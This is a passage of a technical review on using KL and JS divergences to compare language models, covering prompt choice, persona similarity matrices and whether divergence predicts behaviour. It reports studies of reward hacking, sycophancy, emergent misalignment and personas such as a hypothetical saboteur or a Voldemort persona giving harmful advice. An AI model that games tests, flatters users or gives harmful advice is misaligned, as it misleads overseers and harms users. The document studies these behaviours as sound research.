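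The median error was 6.2 percent and the mean error 8.1 percent. These percentages are relative to the distance between the model's position with both edits and the average position of all models with the original prompts, not to the size of the shift. A model far from the average can therefore have a low percentage even if the sum predicts its shift poorly. Changes in average log-likelihood don't depend on this distance, and the correlation between the summed and actual changes was 0.987. In tests with 100 models, the median errors were 8.3 percent on Infinity-Instruct and 6.1 percent on UltraChat. Changes in benchmark scores were also approximately additive, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 across five benchmarks.

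One would expect small edits to be additive, because small changes to a smooth function add up approximately. The experiment covers only two edits, and longer instructions or a new system prompt could behave differently.

Additivity also doesn't show whether the distances between models survive an edit. If a and b are the vectors of two models and v_a and v_b their shifts, the difference between the models after the edit is

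(a − b) + (v_a − v_b).

If a prompt edit changes a response's log-probability by the same amount under both models, the difference between the models stays the same. For example, suppose model A gives a response a log-probability 2 nats higher than model B does. If the edit raises both by 5 nats, the difference is still 2 nats, but if only A receives the edited prompt, the difference becomes 7 nats. Two models that run with different system prompts or chat templates can therefore seem far apart because of the prompts alone.

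Comparing the shifts themselves can be useful. Rawal and Toneva (2023), in *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, replace words with synonyms or swap letters in the middle of words. They search for edits that leave one model's output probabilities almost unchanged, then test whether a second model also keeps its prediction. Two models can disagree on every answer and still ignore the same edits. When they compared BERT, an older language model, with a smaller model trained to imitate it, the smaller model had lost more of BERT's tolerance of typing errors than of its tolerance of synonyms. A prompt set without typing errors could miss this difference. The result also depends on which model is used to find the edits, because edits that barely affect one model may not be the ones that barely affect the other.

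### Which prompts to choose

The best choice of prompts depends on the purpose of the comparison. To find out how much a change will affect users, the natural choice is a random sample of real requests, such as conversations from WildChat. The average divergence then weights each kind of request by how often it occurs, at least among the users who supplied the data. But most requests may have little to do with the fine-tuning, so it takes many prompts to find a change that affects only a few kinds of request.

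Prompts close to the fine-tuning data usually make a change easier to detect. They should be new prompts on the same topics and in the same format, because a model may have memorised its responses to the exact training prompts. An average over such prompts measures how strongly the training affected the kind of input it targeted, and it will usually overstate the change elsewhere. A second set of unrelated prompts shows how far the effect has spread. For example, Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model had a low divergence on instruction-following prompts, which is informative only because it can be compared with the model's higher divergence on mathematics.

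Researchers who test whether one model derives from another favour prompts with many valid continuations. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use random short texts and avoid ones such as "To be or not to", which many models would continue the same way. They count how often two models choose the same next token. No fixed rate of agreement proves a common origin, so they compare the rate with the rates for unrelated control models. On two collections with over 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the pairs their test identified as related were related, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of all related pairs.

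*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used ten language models to write unfinished English sentences, with instructions that ruled out famous phrases and predictable endings. Keeping only sentences of 5 to 20 words left about 100,000 prompts, which cost 22 dollars. The paper's results levelled off somewhere between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts, depending on how many of a model's ancestors it was looking for.

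Open-ended prompts are preferable for measuring divergences too, because two models that agree on an almost certain next token can't diverge much at that position. Qiu and colleagues give the example "The first letter of the English alphabet is". If two models both assign "A" a probability of 0.99, their JS divergence at that position cannot exceed 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007 nats, however different the models are otherwise.

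The results of Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that open-ended prompts raise the baseline divergence between seeds, so values from these prompts can't be compared with values from ordinary conversation. Qiu and colleagues recorded only whether the top tokens matched, so the number of prompts they needed doesn't apply to comparisons of full probabilities, which contain more information per prompt.

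*LLMmap* (2024) uses questions designed to bring out differences between models, so that a trained classifier can identify which model an application runs on. These questions may not work as well for other purposes. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used eight fixed LLMmap questions to trace 22 models to their parents, and ranked the true parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11. This is only weak evidence that the questions work less well for tracing parents, because the sample is small and the encoder that turned the answers into fingerprints was also built for identifying models.

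### Selecting prompts by their results

Prompts chosen because they separate two models cannot show how far apart the models are in general. In the medical model example, the ten prompts with the highest divergence average 0.5 nats, more than 80 times the mean over all prompts. The difference on these prompts is real, so measuring them again would confirm the 0.5, but reporting it as the overall divergence between the models would be a mistake.

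Noise adds a further bias when researchers select the prompts with the highest estimated divergence. Suppose the true divergence is 0.020 nats on each of 1,000 prompts, but the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.010 nats because the researcher sampled few responses. The ten highest estimates will average about 0.047 nats. With new responses, the same ten prompts would average about 0.020 nats.

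Measuring a baseline pair on the selected prompts doesn't give a fair comparison, because those prompts were selected to separate the main pair. One remedy is to repeat the selection for every baseline pair and compare the pairs, each on the ten prompts where its own divergence is highest. If there are several runs of the same fine-tuning, another remedy is to select prompts with one run and measure the divergence with a different one. The result still applies only to prompts of the selected kind, but chance differences in the first run no longer inflate it.

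The choice of prompts can also lower the estimated divergence. When Kishino and colleagues removed the erratic texts, they probably removed some of the largest terms from their KL estimates. Reporting the estimates with and without these texts would let readers judge the effect. The provenance studies avoid both kinds of bias because they choose prompts for their unpredictability, not for how much the compared models disagree on them.

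Researchers can concentrate on interesting prompts without biasing the mean if they define categories in advance and know how common each one is. For the medical model, they could test 50 prompts about medicines and 50 about other subjects, then weight the two averages by their shares of real use: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.006 nats. This gives the right mean with 100 prompts, whereas a simple random sample of 100 often contains no question about medicines. Researchers can also correct for bias at the level of single prompts by dividing each prompt's weight by its probability of selection, provided that every prompt had some chance of being selected.

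### What to state about the prompts

Anyone who publishes a divergence should report where the prompts came from, how many there were, and how they were sampled. They should also describe any filtering, including whether it used the models' outputs, and give the exact chat template and system prompt and the source of the responses. Publishing the prompts themselves is better still, because others can then measure a new model on the same set.

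A comparison should include the median and the highest values over prompts as well as the mean, because they distinguish the medical model from the evenly changed one. Separate averages for each domain let readers recompute the overall mean for their own mix of requests. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) describes a model by its average log-likelihood on each of 17 domains of the Pile. The differences between two models' averages show which domains separate them, and the paper uses these differences to choose training text.

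For the medical model, it might be enough to report a mean JS divergence of 0.006 nats (95 percent interval 0.003 to 0.009) over 1,000 English prompts drawn at random from WildChat, with no system prompt and with responses from the fine-tuned model. The description would also include the median of 0.001 nats and the fact that ten prompts, all about medicines, were at 0.5 nats.

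## Can the divergence tell how similar two personas are?

To compare personas, a researcher gives each one the same questions. The researcher can create the personas with system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation, such as "You are a pirate") or by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model for each one. The researcher then computes the JS divergence between each pair of personas, averages it over the questions, and enters the averages in a matrix with one row and one column per persona. A clustering program can group personas that have low divergences from each other, and multidimensional scaling can plot the personas as points whose distances match the matrix as closely as possible.

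Comparisons beyond the first token of the response need to use the same text for all personas. A simple choice is a fixed set of responses that the model generated without a persona prompt. When the text is the same, the square root of the average JS obeys the triangle inequality, so it is better than JS itself for mapping the personas.

Text written in one persona's voice is a poor choice for comparing personas, because the model's predictions adapt to that voice as the text goes on. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, answer a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The same model then scored each answer under the matching role prompt and under an ordinary assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, the average negative log-probability of the actual tokens was two to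 three times as high under the assistant prompt. By token 80, the gap was much smaller. Measuring divergence over long shared responses can therefore make personas seem more alike than they are when each generates its own text.

### A matrix of three personas

Suppose a user asks whether to keep taking a prescribed medicine. The Assistant, the chat model's default persona, advises the user in plain words to continue. A pirate persona gives the same advice in nautical language. A saboteur persona sounds exactly like the Assistant but advises the user to stop.

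Each answer has ten tokens. Nine are a choice between a plain word and a nautical one, and one is a choice between "continue" and "stop". Every persona gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Where two personas have opposite preferences, the JS divergence is 0.368 nats, and elsewhere it is zero. The averages over the ten tokens are these:

| | Assistant | Pirate | Saboteur |
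|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0 | 0.331 | 0.037 |
| Pirate | 0.331 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Saboteur | 0.037 | 0.368 | 0 |

Clustering joins the Assistant with the saboteur and leaves the pirate alone. If the matrix covers only the token that contains the advice, the Assistant and the pirate are zero nats apart and the saboteur is 0.368 nats from both, so clustering joins the Assistant with the pirate instead. Both matrices are correct, but only the second is useful to someone worried about bad advice.

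Treated as distances, the square roots of the three divergences (0.58, 0.19 and 0.61) form a right-angled triangle, whose two shorter sides represent the differences in style and values. These sides meet at a right angle only because style and values affect different tokens in this case.

Interpreting the matrix also requires a baseline, which can be measured as the divergence between several wordings of each persona's system prompt. If rewording the Assistant's prompt produces a divergence of 0.03 nats, the saboteur's 0.037 is hardly evidence of a different persona. *Back in Style* (2026) uses a similar comparison for simulated customers. For each persona, it computes the average similarity among that persona's own conversations and subtracts their average similarity to other personas' conversations. All the conversations share a customer-service tone, so the similarities are all high, and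 only the difference shows whether a persona is distinct.

### How far other personas are from the Assistant

The closest published evidence comes from G.'s main experiment, which used the same Llama model with 22 personas, including a librarian, a dragon and Shakespeare. Each persona wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The model then read every summary under the Assistant's prompt and answered whether it had written the summary itself. G. compared four quantities for each persona:

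- The claim rate is the average probability with which the Assistant claims the persona's summaries as its own.
- The activation distance is the distance between the model's average internal activations under the two prompts, at an early layer.
- The entropy gap is the average entropy of the next-token distributions under the Assistant's prompt, minus the average under the persona's prompt, while the model reads the persona's summaries.
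- The log-likelihood ratio is the log-probability of the persona's own text under its own prompt, minus that under the Assistant's prompt.

| Quantities compared across 22 personas | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Claim rate and activation distance | −0.88 |
| Claim rate and entropy gap | −0.81 |
| Activation distance and entropy gap | +0.66 |
| Activation distance and log-likelihood ratio | +0.73 |

The entropy gap, which G. describes as a difference in surprise, is not a divergence, because two distributions can have the same entropy but favour different tokens. At each of the nine style tokens in the example above, the Assistant and the pirate have the same entropy, so the gap is zero, but JS is 0.368.

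The log-likelihood ratio is much closer to a divergence. Its average over text sampled from the persona is a Monte Carlo estimate of the response-level KL(persona, Assistant), though only approximately here, because the personas wrote their summaries at temperature 0.7. With 22 personas, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.88. G. does not report the correlation between the log-likelihood ratio and the claim rate, but if both reported correlations with activation distance cover the same personas, the missing correlation must lie between −0.97 and −0.32. The Assistant therefore tends to claim text less often when it comes from personas with a higher KL, though the relation could be weak.

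This supports using KL to rank personas by their distance from the Assistant. But 23 personas form 253 pairs, and only 22 of those include the Assistant. For the other pairs, the relations mostly do not hold. When the model played a distinctive character, such as a pirate or a dragon, while judging authorship, the corresponding entropy gap no longer predicted its claims. Activation distance did poorly too, with an average correlation of only −0.26.

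The claims between such characters were also lopsided. Under the pirate prompt, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with an average probability of 0.97, but under the dragon prompt it claimed the pirate's with an average of only 0.30. A JS matrix has one value for each pair, so it cannot reproduce this difference, while a matrix of KL values in both directions could in principle. The best predictor for distinctive characters was how much lower the entropy was under the character's own prompt than under the Assistant's, and this measure doesn't involve the true author.

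Claiming authorship is also a narrow test of similarity. A one-sentence news summary can reveal a lot about a persona's voice but very little about its values, so G.'s results would probably be much the same if the divergence measured only style.

### Personas trained into the weights

Fine-tuning can build a persona into a model's weights, so that the model needs no system prompt. Researchers often check this training with a classifier that predicts which persona wrote a reply. These classifiers can work well on chat replies but much worse on emails that the same models write while using software tools. A divergence matrix computed from chat replies may therefore not describe the same personas on other tasks.

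A classifier's accuracy isn't a divergence, but it sets a minimum for one. If two personas are equally common and the classifier's error rate is e, then

response-level JS ≥ ln 2 + e ln e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

If a classifier can tell two personas' responses apart with 90 percent accuracy, the response-level JS divergence is at least 0.368 nats. Low accuracy does not put an upper limit on the divergence, because a better classifier might be able to tell the responses apart.

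Personas can also change unintentionally. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several chat models on harmless tasks with six training objectives. They measured persona drift as the probability of answers typical of the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). When they trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, drift became pronounced only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of training, and supervised fine-tuning caused the most drift.

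Training with a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model produced virtually no drift, which fits the idea that a model keeps its persona if its outputs stay close to the original's. But odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without such a penalty, also produced virtually none. The study used KL only as a training penalty, so a direct test would measure the KL divergence of all six models from the original and compare it with their drift.

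Such drift could easily go unnoticed in an average divergence. If a model's probability of choosing the narcissistic answer to a two-option question rises from 30 to 40 percent, the JS divergence is only 0.0055 nats. A consistent shift of this size across hundreds of questions would be a clear change of character, but the average JS divergence would still be 0.0055 nats.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, did measure a divergence. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. Costa and Vicente suspected that it also damages a model's ability to play other characters. They asked four large models to play 100 personas and give ratings from 0 to 5 on 30 questions about morality, ten times each. Then they repeated this with versions fine-tuned on insecure code and on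 secure code, and computed the KL between the overall frequencies of the six ratings:

| Comparison | Mean KL, bits |
|---|---|
| Original models to insecure-code versions | 2.03 |
| Original models to secure-code versions | 0.57 |
| Original models to one another | 0.19 |

Each mean covers all 16 combinations of the four models. The 0.19 includes four comparisons of a model with itself, which are zero; without them it would be 0.25. If we compare each original model only with its own fine-tuned versions, the insecure-code KL is 3.0 to 5.2 times the secure-code KL. Much of the change was a move to the extremes of the scale. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code.

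Costa and Vicente pooled all the ratings, so these KL values describe the model as a whole and don't measure how similar its personas are. If one persona always answered 0 and another always answered 5, and fine-tuning made them swap answers, the pooled KL would be zero.

Two other measures in the study do keep the personas separate. After training on insecure code, the spread between the personas' mean ratings grew by 70 percent on average. Each persona also answered less consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. Robustness, the inverse of the standard deviation across these repeated answers, fell by 75 percent on average, compared with 60 percent after training on secure code, so much of the inconsistency comes from fine-tuning in general.

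A JS matrix could show the opposite trend from the mean ratings. Suppose one persona always answers 3 and another always answers 2. Their means differ by 1, and their JS is the maximum, 0.693 nats, because they never give the same rating. After fine-tuning, the first answers 5 in 80 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, and the second does the reverse. Their means now differ by 3, but their JS has fallen to 0.193 nats. JS treats the ratings as unrelated labels, so it ignores how far apart they are on the scale. It makes sense to report both the JS matrix and the differences in mean ratings when studying a loss of distinct personas.

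### Does style outweigh values?

Most tokens in an ordinary response contribute to its wording, and only a few decide what it recommends. The divergence averaged over tokens may therefore mostly measure vocabulary and style, as in the matrix of three personas.

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can take on a persona's voice without a matching change in conduct. Berczi and colleagues had a language model score how fully a model speaks as a persona and how far its behaviour shifts towards harm. Spiral, a distinctive voice that a short seed prompt brings out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 out of 1 for adoption, yet the model still refused all 40 harmful requests. They didn't compute a divergence, but a model that writes in a new voice must have different output distributions, so Spiral would probably be far from the Assistant in a JS matrix. However, their harm score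 covers only part of a persona's values, so it could miss other changes.

The same study shows that personas can sound alike but behave differently. It used four methods, including a system prompt and fine-tuning, to make GPT-4.1 act as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version that had only seen examples in its context refused, while the others gave harmful advice. A matrix based on "Who are you?" would probably place the four close together, but one based on the question about journalists would separate them.

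Style doesn't always dominate the divergence, though. In the high-divergence samples inspected for *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, the JS divergence was dominated by content words that began items associated with an identity, such as film titles. The prompt was for five films, with only the title and year on each line, which left hardly any room for style.

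That study is only indirect evidence about personas. Its prompts hinted at the user's identity, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration, and did not give the model a character to play. The researchers used JS to find the layers that carry the effect of these hints. Their correlations of up to 0.87 are between changes in activations and changes in the recommended films, not between JS and either of them. They also note that the hints introduce topics of their own, so the model may recommend a related film because of the topic rather than an inferred identity.

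The effect of style on the divergence therefore seems to depend on the response format. A list of titles has content from the first token, while open conversation may start with several tokens that convey only style. No study appears to have measured how much of the divergence between two personas comes from style and how much from values.

### Separating values from style

One way to find out is to split the JS divergence by token. Token v contributes

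½ P(v) ln [ P(v) / M(v) ] + ½ Q(v) ln [ Q(v) / M(v) ],

which is never negative, so the contributions are proper shares of the total. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses this idea with word frequencies, to find the words that most distinguish texts for different demographic groups. For personas, a researcher could add up the shares of greetings, dialect words and punctuation. But some words, such as "sorry", can express both a tone and a decision, so the split will never be completely clean.

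**Forced-choice questions** remove most of the style before the measurement. The model must answer with a letter or a number, and the researcher computes the divergence only over the permitted answers, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. The total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling is also worth reporting, because a model with a pirate persona, for example, may put much of its probability on starting with "Arr" instead. Averaging over different orders of the options removes the effect of a bias toward the letter A.

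*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses questionnaires to build a behavioural alternative to a JS matrix. Each persona is a row of answers, and the Euclidean distance between two rows measures how different the personas are. Unlike JS, this distance accounts for how far apart two ratings are. In *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026), several personas held a discussion, and the similarity of their messages fell from 0.854 after the first concrete scenario to 0.601 after the moderator forced them to choose between two options. The forced choice may have brought out hidden disagreement, but this was a single nine-turn discussion, and the personas might have drifted apart anyway.

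The wording of a question can create a persona's answer. Berczi and colleagues tested whether a Voldemort persona would justify knowledge the character could not have. It did so at a rate of 0.94 when asked a leading question and 0.55 when asked an open one. A forced choice is a leading question by design, and what a persona chooses from a list may differ from what it does without one.

**Style-matched responses** allow longer answers. The researcher writes two answers to each question in the same style, one for each side of an issue, and computes the log-ratio of their probabilities under each persona. If a persona's choice of style is independent of its choice of side, then

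ln [ P(plain, continue) / P(plain, stop) ] = ln [ P(continue) / P(stop) ],

because the probability of the plain style cancels. In the medicine example, this is 2.2 for both the Assistant and the pirate and −2.2 for the saboteur. Repeating the test with both answers in nautical language would check the assumption. The log-ratios should stay the same, and if they don't, the style affects the persona's judgement.

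Another option is to let each persona answer freely and then sort the answers into categories that ignore wording. *Wiki-Talkie* (2026) classifies messages in online discussions by their function and computes JS between the function frequencies of human users and those of language models that imitate them. The same method would work with categories such as "advises the user to continue". A program could also first rewrite every answer in one neutral style, as long as this doesn't soften what the answer recommends.

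**A style-only control** is a persona with the voice of interest but the Assistant's values, such as one told to talk like a pirate and otherwise answer as usual. The control should have its own row in the matrix, so that the persona with the same voice can be compared with it directly. Subtracting the control's divergence from the persona's, with both measured against the Assistant, can fail badly. Suppose the Assistant answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1. The control answers "aye" with 0.9 and "nay" with 0.1, while a treacherous pirate answers "aye" with 0.1 and "nay" with 0.9. Both pirates are 0.693 nats from the Assistant because they share no words with it, so subtraction gives zero. Comparing the treacherous pirate directly with the control gives 0.368 nats.

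### Does the divergence predict how a trait spreads?

Fine-tuning that gives one persona a new trait may also give it to others, presumably most strongly to similar personas. No study appears to have tested this by measuring the divergence between the personas' outputs.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, come closest to answering this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours, including sycophancy and a habit of mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona, using the cosine distance between average activations rather than a divergence. After training, they computed narrowness, the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

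The further a prompt was from the default persona, the narrower the behaviour stayed, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. This result concerns only distance from the default persona, so it doesn't show that a trait trained into a pirate persona spreads more to a dragon than to a librarian.

A second experiment changed the outputs directly. Before training a behaviour under a "playful" prompt, Zhao and colleagues trained the model to respond under that prompt as it would under another one, using ordinary web text. The table gives the distance of the playful prompt from the default and the narrowness of three behaviours afterwards:

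| Earlier training | Distance | Goblin mentions | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful imitates "angel" | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful imitates "competitor" | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| "Echo" imitates "amnesiac" | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Imitating the default persona made all three behaviours spread most widely. This training brings the outputs under the two prompts closer together, which should lower their JS divergence, so the experiment is the best available hint that output similarity matters. But in the last row, extra training left the playful prompt almost as far from the default as before, yet the narrowness of sycophancy still fell from 26.0 to 16.9, which shows that extra training alone can have a large effect. Low narrowness can also mean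 that the model barely learned the behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues also used KL as a penalty to keep the outputs under a reference persona unchanged while training under another prompt. In reinforcement learning, this cut reward hacking (passing tests by cheating) from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt tested, and the model still became more accurate. Limiting a divergence can stop a trait from spreading, but the result doesn't show that a divergence measured beforehand would have predicted the spread.

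Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predict the spread of a trait between subjects instead of personas, and they need no distance at all. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared on others. The two rates follow approximately

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject),

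where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. When they predicted a model that they had left out of the fit, the median R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. A divergence would have to improve on this simple rule to be worth computing.

The rule also shows why measurements on the training subject aren't enough to compare two models. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself projects, β was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Two models can therefore be equally unsafe on medical questions but differ in how unsafe they are on other subjects.

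Removing style from the divergence might even make it a worse predictor of how traits spread. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models trained on stories took on traits of the characters they resembled, and a persona adopted more of a character's traits as prompts made it more like that character. Sarcasm, lists and a closing sentence in French defined the resemblance, and all three are matters of style. A study of how traits spread should therefore test the divergence both with and without style.

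## Do models with a small divergence behave alike?

Two models must behave alike if the response-level KL divergence between them is small enough. But researchers usually measure divergences far above the values that guarantee this, so for most pairs of models only experiments can show how well divergence predicts differences in behaviour.

### What a small divergence guarantees

Take any behaviour that a reader could recognise in a response, such as harmful advice. Suppose that it appears in a share a of the fine-tuned model P's responses and a share b of the base model Q's. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference:

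|a − b| ≤ √( KL(P, Q) / 2 ), with the response-level KL in nats.

The limit applies to every behaviour, including those that nobody has thought to test. It also holds when the rates and the KL are averages over the same prompts.

If P's responses have 500 tokens and the KL is 0.001 nats per token, the chain rule gives a KL of 0.5 nats per response. The two rates can then differ by at most √(0.5/2) = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. Real differences can come close to this limit, since a rise from 26 to 74 percent, or 48 points, needs only 0.50 nats. At 2 nats per response, the limit reaches 100 points, so the rates could differ by any amount. For 500 tokens, that is 0.004 nats per token, about a seventieth of the divergence between small Pythia models that differ only in their random seed.

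The data-processing inequality gives a sharper limit for rare behaviours. It states that no processing of the responses can increase the divergence between two models. Sorting responses into those with the behaviour and those without it is one kind of processing, so

KL(P, Q) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[ (1 − a)/(1 − b) ].

For a behaviour that rises from 1 to 27 percent, the right-hand side is 0.89 − 0.22 = 0.67 nats. Over a response of 200 tokens, that is about 0.003 nats per token. A response-level KL below 0.67 nats therefore rules out such a rise. For responses of 500 tokens, the two inequalities give these limits:

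| KL per token | KL per response | Largest difference in any rate (Pinsker) | Highest possible rate of a behaviour that the base model shows 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 5 points | 2.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 16 points | 5.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 50 points | 22% |
| 0.004 | 2 | no limit | 58% |
| 0.01 | 5 | no limit | no limit |

A model reaches the minimum of 0.67 nats if it changes only how often the behaviour occurs and otherwise keeps the base model's distribution of responses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove the special case in which the model always shows the behaviour. The minimum is then −ln b, where b is the base model's rate of the behaviour, or 4.6 nats if that rate is 1 percent. Sampling from the base model and discarding every response without the behaviour achieves this minimum.

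These guarantees hold only for the response-level KL(P, Q), measured on text sampled from P. The same rise from 1 to 27 percent is possible with only 0.27 nats of KL(Q, P). An average over a fixed corpus gives no guarantee, nor does a KL computed from only the top tokens, because either can miss part of the divergence.

### Why a large divergence may not matter

Suppose a response contains 50 places where either of two words would work equally well. The base model chooses each word half the time, and the fine-tuned model chooses one of them 90 percent of the time. Each choice adds 0.37 nats, so the response-level KL is about 18 nats. This is about 27 times the minimum KL needed for the rise in harmful advice, but the choices don't change what the response means.

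A small fraction of responses can produce a large KL. If one response in 1,000 is gibberish whose log-probability is 1,000 nats lower under the base model than under the fine-tuned one, it adds about 1 nat to the KL. If the response-level JS divergence is large, some set of responses must differ in frequency between the two models by at least JS/ln 2, which is 72 percentage points for a JS of 0.5 nats. But the difference may be only in formatting, such as how often responses use bold headings.

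Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at positions of high KL and found differences of about this importance, mainly in formatting and minor wording. This is weaker evidence against KL than it appears, because the two versions may differ mostly in formatting. When Kempf and colleagues used a language model to compare whole responses instead, they also found more tables, clearer headings and a less narrative style in the newer version. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. Comparing whole responses gave a more useful description of the change, but it didn't reveal a change in values that KL had missed.

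A model with a known harmful change would make a better test, and Kempf and colleagues had one in the Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Their whole-response method found that it gave harmful advice. On 500 new prompts, this difference appeared in 3.4 percent of the pairs of responses, while a difference in length appeared in 82.6 percent. If the original model gives harmful advice once in 1,000 responses, a rise to 3.4 percent requires a divergence of only 0.09 nats. If 90 percent of the fine-tuned model's responses have fewer than 100 tokens, compared with 10 percent of the original's, the change in length requires at least 1.76 nats, 20 times as much. A ranking of positions by KL would therefore probably put the ends of responses well above the harmful advice.

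### KL and forgetting

The best evidence that divergence predicts behaviour concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They produced dozens of models by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, varying the learning rate and other settings. They tested the models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, including tests of general knowledge and programming. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

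Of the quantities tested to explain the gap, KL(base, fine-tuned), averaged over prompts from the new task, best predicted forgetting across training methods. Nobody can list all the old abilities of a large model, so it is convenient that this measure needs only the new task's prompts, which are always available.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from a much smaller network. Shenfeld and colleagues trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The network answered the second question by naming any digit of the right kind, so many different output distributions were equally correct. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy on clothing fell, with about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints for each training method. A quadratic curve through the results gave these values of R²:

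| Change in outputs on the new task | R² for forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL(base, fine-tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned, base) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between the distributions | 0.56 |

For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy.

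A high R² alone is weak evidence that KL causes forgetting, because longer or more aggressive training increases both. Another experiment with the small network partly addresses this objection. The researchers calculated which fully correct labelling of the digits had the lowest KL from the original network and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. The choice of labels thus changed the amount of forgetting as the theory predicted, although Shenfeld and colleagues say they still can't explain why a large KL on one task damages performance on others.

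*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Scores for safety and helpfulness fell as the per-token KL from the base model grew. Most runs stayed at or below 0.3 nats per token, which is up to 60 nats for a 200-token response, far beyond the point where Pinsker's inequality stops giving a limit. The relation is therefore empirical, and no theorem guarantees that it holds for other models. Larger models kept higher scores as KL grew, so KL alone doesn't determine how far scores fall.

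### Where the relation with forgetting breaks down

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the same relation on two small models and three tasks. They compared reinforcement learning with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the model's own correct answers and one on answers from a larger model. Each cell of the table gives the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by KL(base, fine-tuned):

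| Model | New task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Following instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | General knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Following instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
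| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | General knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Arithmetic puzzles | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row, as *RL's Razor* predicts. But between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the model with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six rows. The correlation over all 18 values is 0.52, and the rank correlation is 0.54.

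A KL from one task can't serve as a threshold for another. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 after training on general knowledge, while Llama lost nothing at a KL of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. The puzzle values are presumably high because they are summed over long chains of reasoning. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples, so noise may also explain some of the reversals.

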